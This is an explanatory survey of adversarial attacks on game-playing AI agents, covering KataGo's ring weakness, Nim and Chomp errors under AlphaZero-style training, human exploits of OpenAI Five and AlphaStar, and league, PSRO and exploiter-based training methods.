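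The retrained adversary still beat the transformer regularly on a 13-by-13 board. This suggests that the problem is not that 16 layers are too few to follow a long ring around the board, since the transformer should then cope much better on small boards. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring by hand on an 11-by-11 board, in a position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the intact ring correctly too.

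The experiment shows that convolutional networks are not the only ones with this weakness. Convolution may still make it worse, since a convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison became vulnerable at a lower playing strength. A much deeper transformer might also be less vulnerable. A broader form of Wu's hypothesis could still be right, because even a network that can compare distant parts of the board may learn a local shortcut if the shortcut almost always works.

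The transformer and KataGo still share self-play, tree search and much of their training, including the reward for winning. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since an agent that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never have to correct a bad way of judging groups. This is plausible, and the return of the Flying Dagger weakness is consistent with it. But they changed only the network, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the cause is self-play or something else the programs share.

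Tseng and colleagues combined the two designs in a hybrid network called ResTNet, intended for patterns that span the board, such as rings and ladders. They report that it plays better than a convolutional network of similar size and does better on a set of Wang and colleagues' ring positions, but still gets some wrong. Those positions came from an old attack, so the result does not show how ResTNet would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

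### What would count as a robust program

Exploitability does not distinguish between flawed Go programs, so it is little help in comparing these repairs. Tseng and colleagues propose three other measures.

The first is human robustness. Suppose an all-knowing observer can hand any move to a competent human, who must play it without hindsight. The program is not human-robust if the human would reliably and deliberately turn losses into wins. All the repaired programs fail this test, since an amateur would capture the group inside the ring or not offer the two stones.

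Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than its victim. Researchers can only find an upper limit, because an undiscovered attack may need less. For a win rate of 50 percent, the limit is never higher than the computation used to train the victim, since an equally trained copy would win half the games. Most of the adversaries in the table took far less computation to train than their victims.

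Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program overcomes an attack when it searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search each program needs to beat a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. The programs needed more extra search than this against the strongest ring adversaries, but they recovered much faster against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks. A program can therefore be fairly robust by this measure and still fail the other two measures.

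### Why a fixed attack is cheap to stop

Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to defend itself took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defence took less compute because KataGo only had to deal with one adversary at a time, which played the same narrow strategy in every game and supplied as many examples of it as KataGo needed. KataGo kept losing because the next adversary had to find only one kind of ring that it still misjudged.

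As a rough calculation, suppose ring fights differed in only ten yes-or-no features, giving 1,024 kinds. Finding an attack took an average of about 570 GPU-days per round, so finding one for every kind would take about 580,000 GPU-days, roughly 14 times the computation used for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. The total would be lower if practice with one kind of ring also helps with others, as it probably does to some extent, but higher if there are many more kinds, as Wu's description suggests.

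Tseng and colleagues are hopeful because each defence takes little computation. If researchers could find attacks with much less computation, training against enough of them might eventually fix the weakness. Alternatively, a better learning method might let the program learn to judge rings from fewer examples. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program during an attack, since these attacks rely on a victim that doesn't change. They did not test any of these ideas.

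### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu has kept adding examples. He told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But he still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there can always be some unusual combination of a large ring and complicated liberties that the network has not learned.

KataGo also added experimental support for training transformers in version 1.16.5, from May 2026, and released strong transformer networks that summer. AI Sensei, a site that analyses players' games, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. Tseng and colleagues had found transformers weaker than convolutional networks for the same computation, so that part of their result no longer holds for the best designs.

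As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a ring attack on these new networks, or a test showing that they resist one. Their better reading of complicated fights may well help them with rings, but KataGo's May 2024 network had learned to defeat the attacks known at the time, and a retrained adversary still beat it.

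## Nim: errors measured where every correct move is known

When KataGo loses a ring of stones, it has made a mistake, but researchers often can't say which moves were wrong. They depend on adversaries to find errors or on a stronger engine to judge the moves, and both can miss errors. They can also look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela Chess Zero's evaluations of 400,000 chess positions with its evaluations of their mirror images, which should have the same value. A large difference proves that at least one evaluation is wrong, but not which one.

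A solved game removes this difficulty because the result of perfect play is known. Programmers solved checkers and a few other games largely by working backwards from the end, a method Plaat describes. Nim is easier because a short calculation gives every winning move in any position, so researchers can mark each of an agent's moves right or wrong.

### The rules and the theorem

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

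Charles Bouton published the solution in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 in every column where that count is odd and a 0 where it is even. The player to move is lost, against perfect play, exactly when the nim-sum is zero. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 the calculation is:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
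| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is binary 010, or 2, so the player to move can win by making it zero. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in the twos column. Changing that digit to 0 turns 3 into 1, so the winning move takes two counters and leaves 1, 4 and 5. Changing the same digit in the other heaps would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, which the rules forbid.

The proof has two steps. If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes exactly one heap, which makes the count of 1s in at least one column odd, so the nim-sum is no longer zero. If the nim-sum is not zero, the player picks a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and changes its digit in every odd column. The leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. Every column is now even, so the nim-sum is zero. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who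 keeps doing this eventually takes the last counter.

### AlphaZero's method on five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained agents on Nim with AlphaZero's method. The journal *Machine Learning* had published the study by March 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). In an impartial game such as Nim, both players can make the same moves from any given position, unlike in chess, where each player moves only their own pieces.

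The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The next added a heap of 11, and the largest also had a heap of 13. The agents played against themselves from the full board and learned from the result of each game. Their network was an LSTM, which processes its input one item at a time and stores information about earlier items. Training ran for about 500 rounds.

Zhou and Riis then compared the agents' judgements with the theorem. They tested the value estimate on every position of the smallest board and on 10,000 random positions of each larger one, counting it as correct if it was positive in won positions and negative in lost ones:

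| Heaps | Possible positions | Search visits per move | Value accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "won" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis do not report the last column, which follows from the theorem. Lost positions are rare on these boards (384 of the 3,840 on the smallest), so a program that always answered "won" would do at least as well as the five-heap network. The 90 percent is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned anything about the nim-sum. The low figures on the larger boards are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the sampled positions were lost.

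Zhou and Riis measured how often the move the trained policy rated highest was a winning one, and compared this with random play. The policy did much better than random with five heaps, but was almost indistinguishable from random with seven.

The agents looked better when rated against their own earlier versions. The five-heap agent's rating rose quickly and the six-heap agent's slowly. Even the seven-heap agent's rating rose for about 420 rounds before levelling off, although its policy could hardly pick out a winning move. An agent can evidently get better at beating its predecessors without learning to play the game correctly.

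### A mistake one move from the start

On the full five-heap board, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, and the policy gave this move a probability of 97.9 percent. If the opponent moves first and takes two counters from the heap of 7, the remaining heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning reply is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The policy instead gave a probability of 97.4 percent to taking eight.

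The value network correctly rated that move as losing, at −0.99, so the search tried other moves. It gave the winning move one visit in the first 65,536 and about nine in more than four million. Zhou and Riis blame the policy's overconfidence, but the value estimate for the winning move must have been wrong too. The other leading moves were rated as nearly lost, so a single high estimate for the winning move would have made the search return to it.

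This position is only one move from the start, but the agent probably saw little of it in self-play, because it nearly always opened by taking the heap of 9. The search settings may also have contributed, since a smaller exploration constant makes it easier for the search to neglect a move. Zhou and Riis started the constant at 0.25, a fifth of MuZero's value, after fixed constants between 1 and 3 had worked badly.

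In a six-heap position, more search helped. The winning move received three visits in the first 1,024 simulations, but its share of visits rose to 54 percent after 65,536 and 99 percent after four million. On the full seven-heap board, the policy spread its probability almost evenly and the value network rated every move near zero. Three moves win from that position. Zhou and Riis misprint one of them, but the other two received 1.15 and 0.65 percent of visits after four million simulations, when an even split among the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2 percent.

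These errors do not by themselves make an agent exploitable. Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it wins from the starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. They give the example of one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1. With a hundred heaps of 1, the first player wins by taking the heap of 2, and no later choice matters because every remaining move removes a single counter. An agent that learns this one move is a champion, however badly it judges other positions. Zhou and Riis did not train an adversary, so they did not measure how much an opponent could gain from the errors. In a statement from Queen Mary University of London, Riis describes the agents as "becoming competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions".

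### Why the nim-sum is hard to learn

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, which records whether a count is odd or even. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd, so removing any counter reverses the result. With larger heaps, adding or removing one counter anywhere always turns a lost position, such as 1, 4, 5, into a won one, but a won position may stay won.

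A neural network usually gives similar answers to similar inputs, which works well in Go and chess. A chess player who is a queen ahead is normally still winning if one pawn stands on a different square. In Nim, similar positions are a much poorer guide to a position's value, and part of the position may be no guide at all. If we cover one of the single-counter heaps and can't tell whether it is still there, we can't infer anything about the winner from the rest of the board, whereas in Go we could cover a corner and still make a good guess. KataGo has a related difficulty with rings of stones, since a ring's safety can depend on the whole loop.

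Self-play adds a second problem, because the network learns from the results of games in which both players make mistakes. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) shows how these errors can accumulate. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of reversing the result, the final result is correct only 68 percent of the time. Riis notes that real mistakes need not be independent or reverse the result. Still, an agent that starts with random play gets many wrong labels, and parity is especially hard to learn from them. Poor estimates then lead to poor searches, which produce more games full of mistakes.

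### Was the training too small?

AlphaZero learned Go from 21 million games. Zhou and Riis probably used 100 games in each of their 500 rounds, which would give their agents 50,000. The agents would then have visited each five-heap position about 130 times on average, but each seven-heap position only about once. They may therefore have failed at seven heaps partly because they had too little data. Zhou and Riis accept that their results do not show that AlphaZero's method cannot learn Nim.

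Seven-heap Nim has 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, according to Silver and colleagues, and at that speed it would examine every position in seven-heap Nim in about eight seconds.

The network made errors on five heaps even though self-play with only a final-outcome reward produced enough information to learn most of the correct moves. Zhou and Riis repeated the training with the network replaced by a table that stored a separate policy and value for every position, keeping the search, the number of games and the reward the same. The table's policy reached about 80 percent accuracy, roughly twice the network's. This approach would not work on large boards, because a table cannot generalize to new positions.

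In a second control, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the player with more counters wins. The network learned this within ten rounds. Zhou and Riis conclude that parity was the obstacle in ordinary Nim. But the new game is easier in almost every way, since the same kind of move is best in every position. The test therefore doesn't show whether parity or something else made ordinary Nim hard to learn.

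### Was the network unsuitable?

A network can play Nim perfectly. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes one that plays with three heaps of up to seven counters, using weights that the researchers calculated instead of training. They tested it from all 448 positions that the player to move can win, against every possible reply, and it never lost.

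Riis proves that a restricted kind of network, with a fixed number of layers and connection strengths that cannot grow with the board, cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. The theorem does not explain the failure of Zhou and Riis's agents, because they use LSTMs, which take more steps when there are more heaps. Riis also shows that a network of this general type could keep a running nim-sum as it reads the heaps, but does not train one. Zhou and Riis suggest that a network that ignores the order of the heaps might suit Nim better.

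Riis also tested learning without self-play, training an ordinary network with two hidden layers on a million positions. Each position had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and was labelled with all the winning moves. After 200 passes through the training data, the network chose a winning move in only about 8 percent of test positions. A random legal move would win in roughly 7 percent, so the network had learned almost nothing from the correct labels.

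A second network also received the position before the opponent's last move, and it chose a correct move more than 99.9 percent of the time. The earlier position always had a nim-sum of zero, so the network can find the current nim-sum by comparing the old and new sizes of one heap instead of using the whole board. For example, if the heaps were 1, 4 and 5 and the opponent reduced the 5 to 4, the binary forms of the old and new sizes differ only in the ones column. The agent then needs a move that changes only that column, such as taking the heap of 1.

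Even this network learned in stages. Early in training it was right 54 percent of the time, and in all but two of its 46,206 errors, only the last binary digit of the required change was wrong. Riis does not know why the network learned that digit last. The experiment used one training run per network. The extra information helps only an agent that has already reached a nim-sum of zero.

The lookup table learned from game results alone, while the network failed even when the positions were labelled with every correct answer. Together, these tests suggest that the main fault in Nim is in how the network generalises. But they used different networks and boards, so they do not rule out a separate problem with self-play on larger boards.

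### Is Nim too unlike Go?

We can't reliably infer KataGo's error rate from an agent's results in Nim, because Go has no simple formula for its winning moves and its players do not share their stones. Nim is more comparable to other solved games, which Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used to test AlphaZero's method in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*.

One was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The other was Chomp, an impartial game played on a rectangle of squares. Each player chooses a square and removes it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. For each game and method, Kong and colleagues marked the moves of 60 self-play games with an exact solver:

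| Game | Usual training | Training with recent positions as input | Training with the solver's moves as extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 61% correct | 48% | 95% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47% | 46% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 79% | Not tested | 85% |

With the usual training, the agents never played a perfect game in any of these settings. On the two Chomp boards, they got the first move wrong every time. They played perfectly in the sample games on square boards, but square Chomp has an easy strategy of leaving one row and one column of equal length and then copying the opponent's moves. The agents apparently learned this strategy but not how to win on other boards.

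The Connect Four figure probably overstates the agents' errors. The solver ranks moves by how quickly they win or how long they delay a loss, so it marks a winning move as wrong if a faster win was available. Some of these errors probably occur because the agents are trained only on the final result, which gives them no reason to prefer the faster win.

Seeing recent positions did not help in Chomp, where one move can remove a large part of the board and no simple comparison gives the correct reply. The solver's labels helped a great deal, which suggests that learning from self-play alone had limited the agents. But even the agent that got every move right in its 10-by-11 games chose correctly in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. It may have learned to play the positions that arise in its own games better than other positions.

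Kong and colleagues also looked for positions that the solver rated as lost but whose player went on to win. In Connect Four, these made up 14 percent of the lost positions, and each would give the value estimate a wrong training label. The count leaves out won positions whose player went on to lose. In one 10-by-11 Chomp game, the two players missed a win on three successive moves before the second player found a winning move. The starting position is a win for the first player, but the usual training rule would label it a loss.

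These agents trained on only 7,000 to 14,000 games, so better-trained agents would probably make fewer mistakes. But errors of this kind also occur in Connect Four, which is not an impartial game.

Leela Chess Zero, a stronger program, also has trouble with a small parity problem. Zhou and Riis tested it on a pawn ending built to imitate Nim. Its policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 percent and the winning one 20.7 percent, but its value network evaluated both correctly, and the search corrected the choice after examining three positions. In a harder position from a game against Stockfish, Leela could force checkmate in five moves but did not find it after examining more than a million positions. The mate has no obvious connection with parity, so Leela's failure to find it is better evidence for a general weakness in the search than for Zhou and Riis's explanation.

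### An easier rule, with errors all the same

Raghu and colleagues had earlier identified errors move by move in their attacker-defender game, where the perfect strategy uses a weighted sum. Each piece adds a fixed amount to its group's weight regardless of the other pieces, so the rule doesn't involve the parity that makes Nim difficult.

Suppose there are three levels to climb and seven pieces at the bottom, each with a weight of 1/8. The total is 7/8, and the defender can always win from a total below 1. The attacker divides the pieces into groups of four and three. If the defender destroys the four, the other three move up a level and double in weight, for a total of 3/4. If the defender destroys the three, the other four move up and their total is 1, so the attacker can force a win by dividing the pieces equally on each turn.

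Raghu and colleagues call a move that turns a won position into a lost one a fatal mistake. The defender trained on game results made more mistakes than the one trained on correct moves but fewer fatal ones, especially in games with more levels. The comparison was fairly direct because both defenders had the same type of network, and the one trained on correct moves learned from positions the other had met. A percentage of correct moves, like those for Chomp and Connect Four, can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order.

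Although the rule was simple, the agents made basic errors. When one group contained a single piece and the other was empty, trained defenders sometimes destroyed the empty group, and they did so more often in games with more levels. A single-layer network can represent the perfect strategy, but two of the three learning algorithms had trouble finding it with such a network and did better with deeper ones. An agent can therefore miss a rule that its network could represent even when the rule doesn't involve parity.

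Raghu and colleagues also used the game to compare self-play with other kinds of training. Defenders trained against a learning attacker coped better with an unfamiliar attacker than those trained only against a perfect one. In a separate test, they used one network for both sides. It learned to judge which of two groups was heavier. The defender destroyed the heavier group, while the attacker used the same judgement to search for an even split. This defender clearly outperformed those trained against a programmed attacker, even when all of them faced that attacker.

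Self-play was the better training method in this game, which counts against blaming it for errors in general. But the researchers had built part of the solution into the method by telling both sides to compare the weights of two groups, and that hint may have contributed as much to the improvement as self-play did.

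## Dota 2, StarCraft II and football: exploits by people, and training against many opponents

Nobody knows a formula for perfect play in a modern video game, so developers can't check whether each of an agent's moves is correct, as researchers can in Nim. They have learned about their agents' weaknesses mostly by letting people try to beat the agents.

### The one-on-one bot of 2017

In Dota 2, each player controls a character called a hero. Waves of weak computer-controlled fighters, called creeps, march towards the enemy base. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items. Teams normally have five players, but some tournaments include a one-on-one game, which a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

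OpenAI trained a bot for one-on-one Dota 2, mostly by self-play. It received rewards for winning and for simple measures of progress, such as health and killing blows on creeps. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that in August 2017 the bot beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0 and Sumail, the leading one-on-one player, 6–0.

OpenAI also let visitors at a tournament try to beat the bot by any means. In more than 1,000 games, they found three methods that worked:

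- A player lures the creeps away as soon as they appear and gets them to chase the player's hero around the map. Eventually dozens of creeps are following the hero, and the bot's tower slowly falls.
- A player buys two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, that make the hero much faster than the bot's at the start. This allows a quick first kill, and the player then needs only one more.
- A player hits the bot with three to five "raze" attacks in quick succession before either hero has grown stronger. This takes great skill, but several players rated well below Arteezy managed it.

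The raze attack is close to ordinary good play, but luring creeps has little to do with fighting skill. Luring worked because the bot could not handle a situation so unlike its training.

Pajkatt, another professional, had beaten an earlier version by buying a magic wand unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight and then used the wand to restore his health. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand in self-play because OpenAI had limited it to a few dozen combinations of items, none of which included one. OpenAI added this combination to the list and trained the bot further.

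Two days later, the latest version kept losing health to the first wave of creeps. The team considered going back to an older version, but then noticed that the bot was baiting its opponents into attacking. With further self-play, it learned to counter this trick, because copies of the bot were using it against each other. Self-play could not have fixed the missing wand in the same way, because no copy could have exploited it.

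### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a five-against-five game, with 17 of the 117 heroes. Five copies of the same network each control one hero, without tree search. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat OG, the world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019).

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some before the fighting began. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 percent. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

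Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, and one of them won ten games in a row. A team with an even chance in every game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so this team almost certainly had a reliable method. ONE Esports describes the method. The players avoided large fights, where OpenAI Five was strong, and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no attacking creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to attack buildings and escape.

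A team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the Ancient. The players had bought items that increase damage to buildings, and once the Ancient was exposed, they won by destroying it before OpenAI Five came back to defend it.

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said the agent could learn to handle invisibility but that training would not fix its scripted parts. Those parts included fixed rules for buying items, written by OpenAI's programmers. The programmers varied the purchases at random during training so that the agent would meet opponents with different items. This addressed the kind of weakness Pajkatt had found.

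Brockman also said that nobody had found the easy exploits that players find in ordinary game bots. This seems credible, since thousands of people were looking for them. But the trial did not include a trained adversary, and researchers discovered KataGo's trouble with rings only by training an adversary against it.

Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. This makes OpenAI Five highly exploitable by the formal definition, but Rerun learned by the same method and was probably just the better player.

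### OpenAI Five's dense reward

OpenAI Five received rewards throughout the game. Winning earned every hero on the team 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, and a hero that died lost 1. Gold was worth 0.006 points per unit, so a hero that collected 1,000 gold near the start of the game earned 6 points, more than it would earn for winning.

Three adjustments kept these smaller rewards from dominating:

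- Each hero's reward was reduced by the average reward of the enemy heroes, so neither team could gain from something that helped both equally.
- Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40 percent for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, 1,000 gold was worth only 1.3 points.
- The heroes shared an increasing part of their rewards as training went on, which made them care more about the team's success than their own.

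The discount on delayed rewards also shrank during training. At first, a reward lost about 63 percent of its value for each minute of delay, so five minutes before the end of a game, the result counted for less than 1 percent of its full value. By the end of training, a reward took 14 minutes to lose that much. Even then, the result counted for only about 4 percent of its full value at the start of a 45-minute game.

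In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It learned much more slowly than the agent with the dense reward and played the early game worse, but it learned to coordinate fights towards the end. It also consistently beat a hand-written bot that could defeat beginners. The experiment measured playing strength, so it doesn't show which reward makes an agent easier to exploit.

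OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80 percent of its training games and older versions in the rest. Without older opponents, an agent may learn only to beat its immediate predecessor and forget how to handle other strategies. Each old version had a score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, and versions with higher scores played more often. But all these opponents came from the same training run, so they offered little practice against a team that refused to fight.

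### AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units.

DeepMind's agent AlphaStar won ten private games against professionals in December 2018, five against Dario Wünsch (TLO) and five against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). Only MaNa was playing his usual race, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. On 24 January 2019, MaNa beat a newer version of AlphaStar in a live match.

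*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a match report, attributes MaNa's win to careful scouting and a large army of powerful units called Immortals, which overpowered AlphaStar's army of lighter units called Stalkers. A popular explanation is that he repeatedly flew a few Immortals into AlphaStar's base and withdrew them when its army came back to defend, so the army never got to attack. This would be a clear example of a person steering an agent into repeating a mistake. However, according to a commenter below the report, MaNa himself said the drop of Immortals did not win him the match. The manoeuvre may have helped, but the evidence that it decided the game is weak.

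AlphaStar had also lost the advantage of effectively seeing the whole map at once, which the versions that won in December had. The new version had a restricted view, as a human player does. MaNa, meanwhile, had had time to learn from his five defeats. Wünsch, quoted by Fortune (2019), had stressed how hard it was to face an opponent that played so differently from a human. We can't tell from one game which of these changes mattered most.

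### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in a cycle, and an agent in ordinary self-play can go round the cycle without improving. One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each new policy trains against all earlier ones, chosen with equal probability. In theory the mixture of policies becomes unexploitable, but in practice the agent spends much of its time playing opponents it already beats easily.

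Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar's solution, a league of agents that train against different opponents:

| Agent | Number | Opponents | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents and all past players | Becoming the finished AlphaStar |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents only | Finding weaknesses in the main agents |
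| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All past players | Finding weaknesses that the whole league shares |

Main agents and league exploiters play more often against opponents that beat them. For example, if three past opponents win 60, 30 and 10 percent of their games against a main agent, it plays them in the ratio 6:3:1. As it learns to beat the strongest one, it plays that opponent less often and the others more often.

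A main exploiter does roughly what the adversaries did to the simulated robots, except that its victim keeps learning. DeepMind (2019) compares it to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's flaws, and who doesn't try to become good against everyone. The league regularly saves copies of its agents as new opponents, so a main agent keeps facing old exploits. The exploiters also restart periodically from a network that imitates human players, which encourages them to look for different weaknesses. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 players.

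All of AlphaStar's agents trained to maximise their win rate, and their roles differed mainly in which opponents they met. Agents also received a penalty for acting unlike the network that imitated humans, and some received an extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. AlphaStar's reward was much closer to a final-outcome reward than OpenAI Five's, but AlphaStar depended heavily on human examples. In a small experiment, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used it.

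Vinyals and colleagues also tested the parts of the league in a simplified setting with one race and one map. Main agents trained without exploiters were rated 1,540 against a fixed set of test opponents. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1,824 would win about 84 percent of games against one rated 1,540. By their measure, the whole league's resistance to exploitation also rose, from 6 percent without exploiters to at least 35 percent with them.

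Another comparison shows that training against past versions can keep an agent from forgetting how to beat them, even when it barely raises the agent's overall rating. Ordinary self-play produced a rating of 1,519, and an even mix of self-play and games against past versions produced 1,540. But the self-play agent won on average only 46 percent of games against whichever past version gave it the most trouble, while the agent with mixed training won 71 percent.

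AlphaStar's final version was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players on the game's online service. It played there under anonymous accounts, so people could not study its games and prepare for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these matches do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people played it repeatedly. AlphaStar's main agent later proved fragile against some uncommon strategies.

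AlphaStar's original exploiters evidently missed some weaknesses. The later study *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a specific goal, which made exploiters much better at finding weaknesses. It also trained agents to model the opponent during the game so that they could respond to its play.

### Training against a growing population

The league is closely related to a more general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. PSRO starts with one or more agents and repeats these steps:

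1. Play every agent against every other and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player only chooses which agent to use. Calculate the best mixture, which gives each agent a probability.
3. Train a new agent to beat opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how PSRO escapes a cycle. Suppose the population starts with an agent that always plays rock. The best response is paper, so PSRO adds an agent that always plays paper. The best mixture is now all paper, so PSRO adds scissors. Ordinary self-play would go from scissors back to rock, but PSRO has all three agents in its population, and the best mixture uses each a third of the time, which is perfect play. The mixture's exploitability was 1 with one agent, still 1 with two, and 0 with three.

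In a complex game, PSRO's success depends on step 3, where training finds only an approximate best response and may miss a strategy that would win. If it does, PSRO can stop improving while the mixture still has a serious weakness. A complex game may also contain far more strategies than anyone could practically train agents for, as the nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo suggest.

### How exploitable the trained agents remained

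Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, measured the effect of several training methods in Street Fighter II, a game in which two fighters try to knock each other out. Both sides played the character Ryu, and the agents saw only the screen image. The agents learned poorly from wins and losses alone, so Li and colleagues used a dense reward that credited damage dealt, penalized damage received and added a bonus for winning.

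After training, Li and colleagues froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent, an exploiter, against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. Both fighters have the same abilities, so an agent that nobody could exploit would hold the exploiter to a 50 percent win rate.

| How the agent trained | Training steps per side | Exploiter's win rate, agent on the left | Exploiter's win rate, agent on the right |
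|---|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent | Not given | 99% | 99% |
| Against another learning agent | 46 million | 96% | 91% |
| The same, but with one side learning faster | 46–51 million | 96% | 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 244–262 million | 100% | 95% |
| PSRO | 161–176 million | 97% | 88% |
| AlphaStar-style league | 630–647 million | 94% | 94% |

Li and colleagues conclude that methods such as PSRO and the league make agents more robust than training against the built-in opponent. The table supports this, but the improvement is small. There is also little evidence that training against a population caused it, since two agents trained only against each other did about as well. Averaged over both sides, the exploiter won 93.5 percent of games against those two agents, 92.5 percent against PSRO's and 94 percent against the league's. Results varied by up to five percentage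 points between repetitions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The league also used about 14 times as many training steps as training two agents against each other.

Training against a population of opponents did produce stronger players. The league's best agent on the left was rated 1,682, compared with 1,082 for the best from simple training against another learner. A method can therefore make an agent much better against ordinary opponents without making it noticeably harder to exploit.

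The test may understate PSRO's robustness, because Li and colleagues attacked a single agent from its population rather than the full mixture. PSRO is meant to make the mixture hard to exploit, not each agent in it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an opponent can beat any one of the three agents every time but cannot beat the mixture. This objection applies less to the league, whose main agent is supposed to be robust by itself.

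The agents were also fairly weak, and the game's built-in opponent could beat most of them, so an exploiter might win just by being a better fighter. Li and colleagues did not test for non-transitivity, though doing so would have helped to rule this out. But people also beat the agents fairly consistently with a simple plan of staying in a defensive posture and using low kicks at the right moments, so stronger general play seems unlikely to explain all of the exploiters' success.

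### Searching for mistakes in football

An exploiter usually settles on one way to win, so its success is little evidence of how many other weaknesses an agent has. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) developed MADRID, a method for finding many different mistakes. They tested it on TiZero, the leading agent for simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days with self-play, increasingly difficult tasks and extra rewards along the way.

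MADRID does not train a new opponent. It searches for starting positions in which an existing, usually weaker player does better than TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues used 48 versions of TiZero from different stages of its training and three simple programmed bots. They measured TiZero's failure in a position by its estimated regret:

regret = result of the other player against TiZero − result of TiZero against itself

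A goal for the first-named side counts as +1, a goal against it as −1 and no goal as 0. If a programmed bot always scores against TiZero from some position, while TiZero playing itself from there scores only a quarter of the time and never concedes, the regret is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which means TiZero is missing chances that a simpler player could take.

The search divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores the position with the highest regret found so far for each area and each of the 51 other players. It repeatedly takes a stored position, moves the footballers and the ball slightly, and plays out the new position four times. If the new position has higher regret than the one stored for the same area and player, it replaces it. This stops the search from collecting hundreds of versions of the same mistake in front of one goal.

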